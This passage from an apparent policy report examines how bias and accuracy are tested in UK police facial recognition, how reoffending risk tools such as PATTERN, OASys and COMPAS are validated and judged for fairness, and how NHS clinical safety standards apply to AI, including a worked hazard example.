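Neither test covers live use. The laboratory had examined NEC's NeoFace, which the Metropolitan Police uses for live deployments, in a 2023 study with the same volunteers. With a watchlist of 10,000 and a threshold of 0.6, the true positive identification rate (TPIR) was 89% and about one passer-by in 6,000 caused a false alert, or about eight people in a crowd of 50,000. At lower thresholds, the false alerts fell disproportionately on Black people.

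### What the laboratory means by "equitable"

The laboratory calls a system equitable if it meets any one of three conditions:

1. Performance does not vary between demographic groups, for example because there are no false positives at the threshold in use.
2. Performance varies, but the difference is not statistically significant.
3. The difference is inconsequential for the people concerned in the setting where police use the system.

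IDEMIA meets the first condition at the thresholds where it made no mistakes. The laboratory's Cognitec report gives no such overall verdict. It describes an imbalance that grows as the threshold rises, even though false matches become rarer for everyone.

The second condition is too generous, because a small test is less likely to detect a real difference. At a threshold of 0.85, Cognitec's FPIR was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women, but the laboratory judged the variation not significant. With four times as many volunteers, the same gap might well have been significant. A better rule would require the testers to show that any gap is smaller than a limit set in advance, so that a weak test counts against the system instead of in its favour.

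Cognitec also missed some matches. At a threshold of 0.9, it found 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of White subjects and 87% of Black subjects. The laboratory reasons that a missed match has little effect on the person in the photograph. That is true of a suspect, but a missed match can seriously affect a missing teenager, or a victim whose attacker the police fail to identify.

The officers who check the candidates largely determine whether a difference matters in practice, and the laboratory did not test them. Other research gives little reason to assume that they catch most mistakes. In a 2015 experiment by the psychologist David White and colleagues, people picked a face from lists like those the software produces, and were wrong more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used such software every day did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners beat both groups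 by about 20 percentage points, so training and selection can help. The Home Office could run a similar test on police operators by giving them several hundred candidate lists, half without the right person, and counting how often they chose someone innocent from each ethnic group.

### How police chose the threshold

Given the laboratory's results, police have to choose a threshold, and they did so before the public knew about the bias. Liberty Investigates, a journalism unit based at the campaign group Liberty, reported in December 2025 that police leaders had learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the next month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to the council's documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches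 returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. The Home Office and the council would not tell the reporters which threshold was in use.

That drop is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's figures. In the test, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 lost only about 8% of the correct matches. If the same was true of police searches, then before the change about 15% of searches found the right person and 41% returned only strangers, which together make up the original 56%. Alternatively, police photographs may be so much worse than the volunteers' that the higher threshold discarded many correct matches too. In that case, the laboratory's accuracy figures would be a poor guide to real searches. Police could find out which explanation is right by following up a sample of the lost leads.

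The official account emphasises human safeguards more than the threshold. The government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* says policing is confident that training, processes and operational practices protect the public from the bias, and that the NPCC has updated its equality assessments. Police treat a match as intelligence to investigate, and a lower threshold may produce the only lead in a rape or murder case. This is a reasonable argument for accepting some false candidates. But it relies on the human checks, which nobody had measured, and it doesn't explain why most of the extra false candidates should be Black and Asian people.

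Outside bodies had no chance to test the argument at the time. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, Home Office ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024 and received the final report in April 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, heard in late November 2025, about a week before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. APCC (2025), the association of the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, also responded on the day of publication, and its leads on forensics and race disparity attributed the lack of known harm in individual cases more to luck than to design.

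### What *Bridges* requires

The courts had already told police to look for this kind of bias. South Wales Police scanned Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, with live facial recognition in Cardiff in 2017 and again in 2018. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the force had acted unlawfully in three ways:

- **Too much discretion.** The force's rules left individual officers to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The interference with private life was therefore not "in accordance with the law", as the European Convention requires.
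- **A faulty data protection assessment.** The force had wrongly assumed that its scanning did not infringe the right to private life, so the assessment did not deal properly with the risks.
- **No inquiry into bias.** The force had never taken reasonable steps, itself or through an independent tester, to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased, and the force could not meet its equality duty by citing the supplier's trade secrets. Having an officer check each match before anyone acted on it was not enough either, because people also make mistakes. The court did not ban the technology, and it agreed with the lower court that the two deployments had been proportionate, given their benefits and the small effect on Bridges himself.

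*Bridges* concerned live use, but the equality duty covers retrospective searches too. The Home Office did what the judges had asked for when it commissioned the laboratory, although police had been able to search the national database by face since 2014. The judges did not set a limit on acceptable bias or specify what a force must do when it finds bias. A force that has read the Cognitec results and keeps a low threshold has clearly inquired into bias, but it would still need to justify the effect on Black and Asian people under the ordinary law of indirect discrimination.

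### What inspectors found in use

After the Cognitec results, the government asked HMICFRS, the inspectorate of police forces in England and Wales, to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, sets out the inspectorate's main findings of November 2026. Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. Officers sometimes relied too heavily on a possible match without making enough other checks. Forces did not always log their searches, and they kept custody images they should have deleted.

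These findings weaken the official defence of the lower threshold, which depended on careful checking. The 74% figure suggests that many searches run at a low threshold. It is not evidence of accuracy, because a search with no threshold would return candidates every time. The gaps in the logs also make the government's question hard to answer. If nobody recorded that a search had led officers to a suspect, neither an inspector nor the suspect's lawyer can trace a mistake back to the search.

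The ICO's August 2026 report on its audits of a sample of police forces found mixed compliance with data protection law, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. The ICO supports responsible use of facial recognition and wants clear senior oversight of the staff who use it. Forces that keep testing after launch can stop before a court or regulator orders them to. Essex Police paused its live deployments before its audit because it had identified possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

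### The arguments for and against use

Police defend their use of facial recognition mainly by citing arrests. The Home Office credits fixed live facial recognition cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including people wanted for rape, kidnap and sexual assault. The Metropolitan Police reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21%. Supporters add that an officer makes the final decision, and that officers also make mistakes when they look for wanted people by eye, but nobody counts those mistakes.

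The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people. The fall in crime is much weaker evidence, because the Home Office gives no figures for a similar area without cameras. According to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, the Met also said that the system scanned almost half a million people and gave "just one false alert". Statewatch, a civil liberties group, could not confirm this because the Met had not released the full evaluation. Even if there was only one false alert, the Met scanned roughly 2,900 people for each arrest, nearly all of them of no interest to the police.

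Campaigners object to the scanning itself as well as to the errors. A perfectly accurate camera would still check the identity of everyone on a street without grounds for suspecting them, and people might stay away from a protest or a mosque because of it. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used correct matches to stop 86 registered sex offenders, and arrested 7 for breaching the conditions imposed on them. Supporters would cite those arrests as a benefit, while campaigners would object that police stopped the other 79 without arresting them.

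Rare errors can also be serious. In February 2024 the Met's live system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black man who volunteers with an anti-knife-crime group. Officers held him for more than 20 minutes and asked for his fingerprints, although he showed them identification. The officers were supposed to catch false matches, but they trusted the match over his documents. In June 2026 digital rights groups wrote jointly to the Home Office, listing minimum protections for the coming law and arguing that police use must be strictly limited (Computer Weekly, *Civil society*, 2026).

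Better tests can show how often a system is wrong, about whom, and whether officers notice, but Parliament and the courts still have to decide whether it is proportionate for police to scan a crowd in the first place.

### The planned law and PoliceAI

On 4 November 2026 the government announced a law to replace what the Home Office calls a "patchwork" of existing rules. Police use would have to be proportionate and based on intelligence that wanted people may be in the area. Forces could use only technology that had passed rigorous independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog would advise on standards and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a force using a system. The government would consult the watchdog when writing a statutory code of practice. Ministers say in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026)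 that the watchdog will take over and expand the work of existing oversight roles.

These are still proposals, but police use of facial recognition is growing. The same announcement mentions £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans. Until Parliament passes the law, forces remain bound by the *Bridges* judgment, equality law and data protection law.

PoliceAI, a national centre for AI in policing, is meant to do some of the testing. The January 2026 policing white paper promised that the centre would help forces check tools before use and keep a public register of the tools in use and the checks behind them. The November announcement quotes the centre's director supporting facial recognition and clearer rules, but does not mention the register. To be useful, a register entry for a face-matching system would need to give the algorithm version, the threshold, the database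 size and both error rates for each group at that threshold.

The code of practice could also require a force to tell the watchdog before it changes a threshold, and to publish the expected effect on each group. The Cognitec episode showed that, without such a rule, police chiefs could lower a threshold in private a month after raising it to reduce bias. With a change like the one in 2024, police would have to publish an estimate of how many more innocent Black women would appear on candidate lists.

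## How are tools that predict reoffending assured?

The laboratory that tested police facial recognition knew whose face was in every photograph. Nobody who tests a tool for predicting reoffending has that advantage, because the answer lies in the future and the score itself can change it. Most of these tools are much simpler than face-matching software. They give points for facts such as age and past convictions, add up the points and sort people into risk bands. Officials use the results at four stages of a case:

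- **Bail.** Judges in many American courts see a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another offence before trial.
- **Sentence.** A judge may read a score in a report before choosing between prison and a community sentence.
- **Prison.** Staff use scores to set security levels and to choose whom to support, as with the Violence in Prisons Estimator.
- **Release and supervision.** Scores affect when some prisoners leave and how closely probation officers then watch them.

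In England and Wales, prison and probation staff use the Offender Assessment System (OASys) on more than 1,300 people a day, according to Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*.

### Mistakes that nobody sees

If a court releases a man with a low risk score and he commits a robbery, the police and the victim find out, but a man in a cell cannot show that he would have stayed out of trouble. Officials therefore hear about scores that were too low far more often than scores that were too high, which encourages caution.

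The missing outcomes also distort tests. Researchers can check a bail tool only against people whom judges released, and judges may have released them for reasons missing from the data, such as a supportive parent in the courtroom. Comparing judges who receive cases at random partly solves this. Suppose a strict judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 126 reoffend, and a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000, of whom 198 reoffend. The lenient judge's 200 extra releases lead to 72 extra reoffenders, so about 36% of the people whom only the strict judge would detain would reoffend if released. This works only if the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues applied a more elaborate version to bail cases in New York City and estimated in 2018 that an algorithm could cut failures to appear in court by up to 25% without detaining more people.

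Scores can also affect the outcome they predict. As in the prison example, closer attention to people with high scores can expose offences that would otherwise go unnoticed. It can also prevent offences, which makes an accurate score look wrong.

Tools used at release are easier to test, because most prisoners leave eventually and researchers can follow nearly all of those who do. But records of reoffending are still incomplete. Reviewers in the US usually count arrests and those in England and Wales count convictions, so someone who offends without getting caught is counted as not having reoffended.

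### What validation means

Validating a risk tool mainly involves testing its discrimination, which is how well it ranks people by risk, and its calibration, which is how well its predicted reoffending rates match the real ones. Discrimination is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

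A tool can have good discrimination but poor calibration. If it predicts a 10% risk for people who reoffend at a rate of 20%, and a 20% risk for people who reoffend at 40%, it ranks the two groups correctly but every figure is half what it should be. Discrimination is enough for a prison that wants to offer 50 places on a course to the 50 riskiest people. Calibration matters when a fixed figure, such as a 30% risk, triggers a consequence.

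A tool also needs testing on the people it will score. Police in another country may solve more crimes, and its courts may imprison different people, so the same score can correspond to a different rate of reoffending. OxRec, a tool for predicting violent reoffending, was developed in Sweden. *Rethinking how we assess the risk of violent reoffending* (Dickson, 2025) explains why it might help in England and Wales, where about one in four people convicted of a serious violent crime offend again within two years. *External validation of a risk assessment tool (OxRec) of violent reoffending* (Dickson, Short and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on people released from English prisons that measures discrimination and calibration, at risk thresholds set in advance.

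Courts and prisons sometimes use these tools before anyone has validated them on the local population. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from a commercial tool called COMPAS. The court required reports containing the scores to include a warning that nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin's population.

Validation also goes out of date as policing, law and patterns of crime change, so agencies need to repeat it. Testers have to state what they measured when they report the results. Michigan's prison service was due to start a trial of a new classification system on 1 December 2026. Cartwright (2026) reports in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that officials expect it to predict violence about 30% more accurately, but their announcement did not explain the figure. It could mean, for example, that the AUC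 would rise from 0.60 to 0.78, or that the system would find 13 of every 100 violent prisoners instead of 10.

### PATTERN, the US federal tool

The First Step Act of 2018 requires the US federal prison service to score prisoners' risk of reoffending, and the Department of Justice to review and revalidate the system every year. The tool, PATTERN, gives each prisoner one score for any reoffending and another for violent reoffending, with separate versions for men and women. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards leaving prison for every 30 days they spend in approved programmes. They can earn another 5 days only if both scores fall in the minimum or low band.

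The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. Two outside consultants used prison records to calculate scores on the tool, PATTERN, and checked who was rearrested or returned to federal prison within three years. Using each person's last score before release, the AUC ranged from 0.745 to 0.776, depending on the version of the tool and the length of follow-up. The table shows how many people in each risk band reoffended within three years, using the version that predicts any reoffending.

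| Risk band | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Low | 31.4% | 33.7% |
| Medium | 58.9% | 55.8% |
| High | 77.5% | 69.7% |

The bands clearly separate people by risk, but they are often wrong about individuals. Among men in the medium and high bands, 32% did not reoffend. On the violence version, 68% of men in those bands had no arrest for violence in three years. A prisoner who scores high on that version loses the extra credit, even if he does not score high on the other.

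The same score also corresponds to different risks in different groups. On the version that predicts any reoffending, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same score, and Black women were 7.9 points less likely than white women. Both gaps had grown since the previous review. Native American men were 12.5 points more likely to reoffend than white men with the same score. On the version that predicts violence, Black men were instead 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same score to have a new arrest for violence.

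These figures depend on arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, the tool overstates Black prisoners' risk of reoffending by more than the review found. The prison service has worked with the University of California, Berkeley since 2023 on a measure based on convictions. That measure would help only to the extent that courts correct any bias in arrests.

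Regular review has had some effect. After the January 2021 report found errors in PATTERN's scoring and coding, the department rebuilt the tool and adopted the new version in April 2022. It also moved the boundaries between risk bands, which reduced the racial impact. But the new version still predicted differently by race, much as the original had. The National Institute of Justice calls this its leading concern about PATTERN, and its consultants are still looking for a solution.

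Everyone studied in the August 2024 review left prison before PATTERN came into use in January 2020. The scores could not have changed how anyone was treated, so the review is a cleaner test of prediction, but it cannot show how well the tool works in practice. The next review was meant to cover the first prisoners whom staff had scored before release. The law requires a review every year, but in January 2026 the 2024 review was still the newest one of PATTERN on the Federal Bureau of Prisons website.

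GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, found that staff had completed only about 75% of 57,902 initial risk assessments within the required 28 days. It also found errors in the records of which prisoners had taken part in programmes. Completing programmes lowers a prisoner's PATTERN score, so a missing entry could leave the score too high.

### The probation tools in England and Wales

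The Ministry of Justice's own analysts, with outside reviewers, carried out the latest broad review of the tools used in England and Wales. Craik, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Revalidation*, studied everyone on probation on 30 June 2018 and everyone who began a community sentence in the following six months. They measured discrimination with a statistic related to the AUC that also accounts for how soon people reoffend. The table gives their verdicts on the main tools in use at the time.

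| What the tool predicts | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Any reoffending (OGRS3) | Good | Good |
| Non-sexual violence (OVP1) | Good | Acceptable |
| Serious non-sexual violence (part of RSR) | Good | Good |
| Sexual offences involving contact (OSP/C) | Very large error | Acceptable |
| Offences involving indecent images of children (OSP/I) | Large error | Excellent |
| All serious reoffending (RSR, which combines the three above) | Small error | Good |

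Both tools for sexual offences predicted too little reoffending. The images tool was the best at ranking people by risk, so a review that measured only this ability, known as discrimination, would have rated it highest. An officer who trusted its figures might have supervised some people less closely than their risk justified.

The Ministry of Justice then developed replacements for both tools, which it describes in *The Actuarial Prediction of Sexual Reoffending*. In an accompanying policy paper, it cited the need to keep its tools consistent with changes in reoffending and in the law. Revalidation serves this purpose, but it was slow here. The analysts published their findings six years after the date of their snapshot.

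Craik and colleagues also found that better tools were available but not in use. A newer version of the violence predictor had good discrimination, while the discrimination of the version officers used was only acceptable. The risk of reoffending falls the longer someone goes without offending, but the tools used to predict general reoffending and violence did not account for this.

More changes are likely. The Ministry of Justice's *Risk of serious violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (2025) explores whether new algorithms, or new data from prisons, probation and police, could improve predictions of serious violence. According to the campaign group Statewatch, the government also planned to replace OASys with a new digital tool in 2026. Statewatch reports that prisoners complained they could not get false information in OASys corrected. A new model that used the same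 records would not fix that problem.

### COMPAS and the arithmetic of fairness

A tool can be equally reliable for two groups by one measure and look unfair by another. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the ratings were about equally reliable for both groups. Of the defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

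Both sets of figures were correct. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why they conflict, using four quantities:

- **p**, the base rate, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool did not rate high risk.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the tool rated high risk.

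Take a group of N people. Np of them reoffend, and the tool correctly rates Np × (1 − FNR) of these as high risk. For every correct high rating there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong high ratings is Np × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. Dividing by the N(1 − p) people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 for each of two groups of 1,000 people. Half of group A reoffend, but only 30% of group B do.

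| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 325 | 195 |
| Others rated high risk | 217 | 130 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| **False positive rate** | **43%** | **19%** |

A high rating is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But someone in group A who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a high rating as someone in group B who would not. No tool can make all three measures equal across the groups unless both groups reoffend at the same rate or every high rating is correct.

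Not every gap in false positive rates is unavoidable. In the PATTERN review, the false positive rate for any reoffending was 19% for white men and 41% for Black men, while the base rates of reoffending were 43% and 50%. If Black men had had the same positive predictive value (0.72) and false negative rate (0.37) as white men, the formula would give them a false positive rate of 24.5%, so the difference in base rates does not explain the whole gap. The rest arises because PATTERN put 59% of Black men in the medium and high bands, compared with 38% of white men. Some of this remaining gap might persist even with a perfectly calibrated score, because risk may be spread differently within each group.

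### What a fairness claim has to specify

Because these measures conflict, "the tool is fair" is too vague a claim to put in an assurance case. A testable claim would be that, among men released from federal prison, Black and white men with the same PATTERN score for any reoffending have three-year rearrest rates within 3 percentage points of each other. This specifies the population, groups, score, outcome, period, measure and largest acceptable gap. The 2024 review found a gap of 6.6 points, so the claim would fail.

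If the claim concerns a risk band instead of a score, it also has to give the cut-off. The team should explain why it chose that measure. At bail, a false positive can mean weeks in jail for someone who would have caused no trouble, so there is a strong case for limiting the false positive rate in every group. When staff use the tool to offer places on a voluntary course, the people it misses lose more than those it wrongly flags, so the false negative rate matters more. Whichever measure the team chooses, it should publish the others too, so that the people the choice disadvantages can see how it affects them.

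Setting a different cut-off for each race could equalise the false positive rates, but it would raise a similar legal problem to adjusting the prison estimates by ethnic group.

### A framework for criminal justice agencies

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) sets out how an American police force, court or prison service could decide whether to use an AI tool. The council is a think tank, and the task force behind the framework includes police executives, technology developers, civil rights advocates and people who have been in prison. Microsoft is among its funders. A county court that wanted a bail tool would go through these steps:

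1. **Readiness.** The court defines the problem, explains why AI would solve it better than the alternatives and decides how to measure success. If too many defendants miss hearings, for example, text reminders might work as well as a score. The court also checks that it has the data, staff and legal advice to run a tool, and pauses if it does not.
2. **Prohibited systems.** Six questions screen out unacceptable uses, such as a system that decides on detention without the possibility of substantial human review, or one that impairs someone's right to appeal. A "yes" to any of them rules the tool out unless the court can fix the problem.
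3. **Complexity.** The court asks whether anyone can trace how the tool reaches a result, whether the same inputs always give the same output, how hard it is to test and whether it keeps learning.
4. **Classification.** The court compares the tool with its current practice and rates both risk and opportunity as low or substantial. Any influence on pretrial detention makes the risk substantial. If independent evidence shows a real improvement, the court can proceed with extra safeguards. If not, there is a strong presumption against the tool.
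5. **Procurement.** The contract sets performance standards, rights to data and audits, and a way to end the deal. If the supplier refuses the required terms, the court looks elsewhere or reconsiders whether to use AI.
6. **Implementation.** The court runs a pilot against its existing practice and makes a formal decision to go ahead or stop. For a tool with substantial risk, it also needs validation by experts independent of both court and supplier, a community advisory committee, and a way for defendants to challenge decisions that the tool influenced.
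7. **Monitoring.** The court tracks errors overall and by demographic group. It reassesses the tool at least once a year, and sooner if the tool or its use changes.

The framework rightly starts with the problem, because a court can then still decide that it does not need a tool. It also sets a deliberately low threshold for substantial risk, where anything from 4 upwards on a scale of 1 to 10 could count. The complexity step is less useful for tools like PATTERN, a transparent list of points that always gives the same answer for the same facts. PATTERN would count as simple, but the same score still corresponds to different risks for people of different races.

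The main weakness is that the agency judges its own answers and does not have to follow the framework. The Council on Criminal Justice notes that fairness measures can conflict but leaves agencies to choose one and decide how large a gap to accept. It planned to publish case studies later in 2026. The most useful would cover an agency that rejected or changed a tool because of the framework.

### Do people correct the scores?

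Defenders of risk tools often say that the score is only advice and a person makes the decision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on this argument in *Loomis*, where it said that a score must not determine the sentence. The argument holds only if people override the score when it is wrong and follow it when it is right.

American studies of bail give little evidence that risk assessments lastingly change judges' decisions, or that most judges improve on an algorithm by overriding it. Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment from 2011. Megan Stevenson found that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more defendants, and then gradually returned towards their earlier practice. Alex Albright, also studying Kentucky, found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation for lenient bail when a moderate-risk defendant was Black than when a similar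 defendant was white. In a 2023 study of bail in one American city, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, but a court cannot assume that its own judges are among them.

Probation officers do not seem to predict reoffending much better. Thomas Cohen and colleagues reported in 2016 that when US federal officers overrode a risk level, they nearly always raised it. The people they moved up reoffended at about the rate the original level had predicted.

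Judges sometimes override risk scores for reasons other than prediction. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges in Virginia gave young defendants lighter sentences than their risk scores implied. Young people reoffend more, but the law has long treated them as less to blame. A judge who shows leniency for that reason is doing the job properly, even if the override makes the prediction worse. Stevenson and Doleac also found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending.

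A court or probation service therefore needs evidence about the decisions people make with the tool, as well as about the tool itself. As with the benefits triage tool, the strongest evidence comes from a trial that hides the score in a random selection of cases. Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and found that seeing the score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. If that is typical, the harm critics fear from biased scores and the benefits sellers promise from accurate ones are both overstated.

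The Council on Criminal Justice wants agencies to record the reason for every override and publish how often overrides happen. Their frequency does not show whether they were right, so an agency should also check how many of the people affected reoffend. Suppose officers move 300 people from low to high risk and 45 of them (15%) reoffend. If 15% of the people left in the low band also reoffend, the officers probably did not pick out higher-risk people whom the tool had missed. Closer supervision might have prevented some offences among the 300, so the agency could also ask a second officer to review a sample of the files without seeing the score or the first officer's decision.

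Officers also need enough time to disagree with a score. McClory Tiarks (2026), writing about AI in the Probation Service of England and Wales, says the promise of lower costs and faster work is particularly appealing while the service is under strain. If those savings depend on officers spending less time on each case, the service should test how many wrong scores officers catch in that shorter time.

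## How is AI assured in health services?

Hospitals had ways to test treatments and equipment, and to report failures, long before AI. Doctors have compared treatments in randomised trials since the 1940s, companies need approval to sell many medical devices, and staff report incidents in which equipment harmed a patient or nearly did. NHS staff now use AI to spot strokes and skin cancers, according to the UK government's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), and the same methods apply to it. A probation service with a new risk tool, by contrast, has to work out largely for itself how to test the tool and whom to tell when it fails.

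Some of the best evidence about medical AI comes from a randomised trial in Sweden. Kristina Lång and colleagues divided about 106,000 women attending breast screening into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, AI scored the scans first, then one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, and using AI cut their reading workload by 44%. Few AI tools have gone through a trial like this, so for most tools hospitals depend mainly on safety cases, device approval and their own tests.

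### Two standards and a handover

In England, two NHS standards govern the clinical risks of health software, including AI. DCB0129 applies to the companies that make it, and DCB0160 to the hospitals, GP practices and care providers that use it. The standards combine first-party and second-party assurance. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management who approves the safety documents. It also keeps a hazard log, which lists each way the software could harm a patient, with the causes, the controls and a risk score. Before the software goes live, the organisation writes a clinical safety case report to argue that the remaining risks are acceptable.

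The hospital uses the supplier's documents as the starting point for its own. Buyers can ask for these documents and should receive them, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*. The hospital is responsible for carrying out some controls, and Concentric Health's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*, written for hospitals that use the company's patient consent software, has a section where the hospital lists these from the supplier's hazard log. Without such a list, a supplier may assume that the hospital will train its staff to double-check the software, while the hospital assumes that no check is needed. For some systems, NHS England also reviews the supplier's documents before it authorises release, as it explains in *Clinical Safety*.

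The standards date from 2009 and the current versions from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes 11 focus groups held in 2025. All of them wanted the standards to stay mandatory and said that rules on AI governance were missing. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*. The 2018 versions apply until NHS England revises them.

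Health bodies are legally required only to "have regard" to the 2018 versions of the standards, even though these are called mandatory. They must take the standards seriously but may depart from them for a good reason. Parliament has since created a duty to comply with information standards and extended it to IT suppliers, and NHS England is likely to use these powers for the next versions.

The NHS has simplified a separate checklist for buying digital products. HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed to create “simpler, more trusted pathway”* (2026) reports that the form that came into use in April 2026 has 25% fewer questions and no longer requires the supplier's named safety officer to have taken NHS Digital's training. Fewer duplicate questions should save time, but dropping the training rule removes an easy check on whether the officer knows the job.

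### A worked hazard: the missed collapsed lung

An imaginary hospital takes 60,000 chest X-rays a year and buys a tool that labels each image urgent or routine. Radiologists read urgent images within an hour, but routine ones can wait up to three days. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The hazard is that the tool labels a collapsed lung as routine. The cause might be a faint image or a patient lying at an odd angle. As a result, nobody reads the X-ray in time, the lung gets worse and the patient may die.

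The hospital scores the hazard on the matrix in the standards' guidance, which combines severity with likelihood:

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A risk score of 5 is unacceptable, and the hospital must reduce a 4. It may accept a 3 only if reducing the risk further is impractical, and a 2 if the cost of reducing it further outweighs the benefit. A 1 needs no action.

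Severity depends on how many people the hazard could harm and how badly. One death is "major" and several are "catastrophic". In the NHS's *111 Referral Standard*, a severe injury to one patient who should recover soon is "considerable". The scale describes likelihood in words, so the hospital gives them rates: "high" means at least once a year, "medium" once in one to ten years, and "low" once in ten to a hundred years. Adapting a scale like this is normal practice. The Business Services Organisation (2026), which supports health services in Northern Ireland, allows it for a similar matrix.

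About 300 of the year's X-rays show a collapsed lung, and the tool misses 6% of them, or 18. Ward doctors notice 12 of those. The other 6 wait in the routine queue, and one in six of these patients comes to serious harm. That is about one patient a year, so the initial risk has a high likelihood, a major severity and a score of 4.

The supplier lowers the score at which the tool labels an image urgent, which cuts the share of missed cases from 6% to 2% but gives radiologists about ten more urgent images a day. The hospital promises to read every routine image within 12 hours, which cuts the chance of serious harm from one in six to one in 25. It also trains ward staff not to read "routine" as "normal". Training is the weakest control because it relies on busy people remembering it, so the hospital does not count it when scoring the risk.

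The tool should now miss 6 cases a year, of which ward doctors notice 4. The other 2 patients are left waiting, each with a one-in-25 chance of serious harm, so serious harm should happen about once in 12 years. The likelihood falls to low, but the severity stays at major because a patient could still die, which gives a residual risk score of 3.

Queue records for three months show that radiologists read 99.6% of routine images within 12 hours. The supplier supports its 2% miss rate with a test on images of 1,000 collapsed lungs from other hospitals, in which the tool found 980.

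The safety officer also asks for a local test. For three months the tool labels every image but nobody sees the labels, and radiologists read everything as before. They find 75 collapsed lungs. The tool labelled only 69 of these (92%) as urgent. It found 43 of 44 on images from the main X-ray rooms but only 26 of 31 on images from the portable machines that staff wheel to very ill patients. If the hospital used the tool for all its X-rays, it would miss about 24 cases a year, and someone would come to serious harm about once in three years.

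That is four times the risk in the safety case, but it still scores 3 on the matrix. The matrix is too coarse to show the change, so the log needs to contain the estimated rates as well as the scores. The hospital decides to keep portable images out of the tool and read them in order of arrival. The result for the main rooms looks good, but with only 44 cases the true rate could be as low as about 88%. For the first year, the hospital therefore compares every final report with the tool's label and counts the misses.

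A hazard log also covers only the harm a tool could do. To decide whether the tool is worth having, the hospital needs to know how many patients radiologists treat sooner because of it.

### What device approval adds and leaves out

Software with a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, is also a medical device under UK law, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates. The manufacturer states the device's intended purpose, which determines its risk class and how much evidence it needs. For the riskier classes, an independent "approved body" checks that evidence before the device goes on sale. The manufacturer must then monitor the device in use and report serious incidents. Device rules also cover more people than the two NHS standards. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that device rules also cover risks to users and surroundings, whereas DCB0129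 covers only risks to patients.

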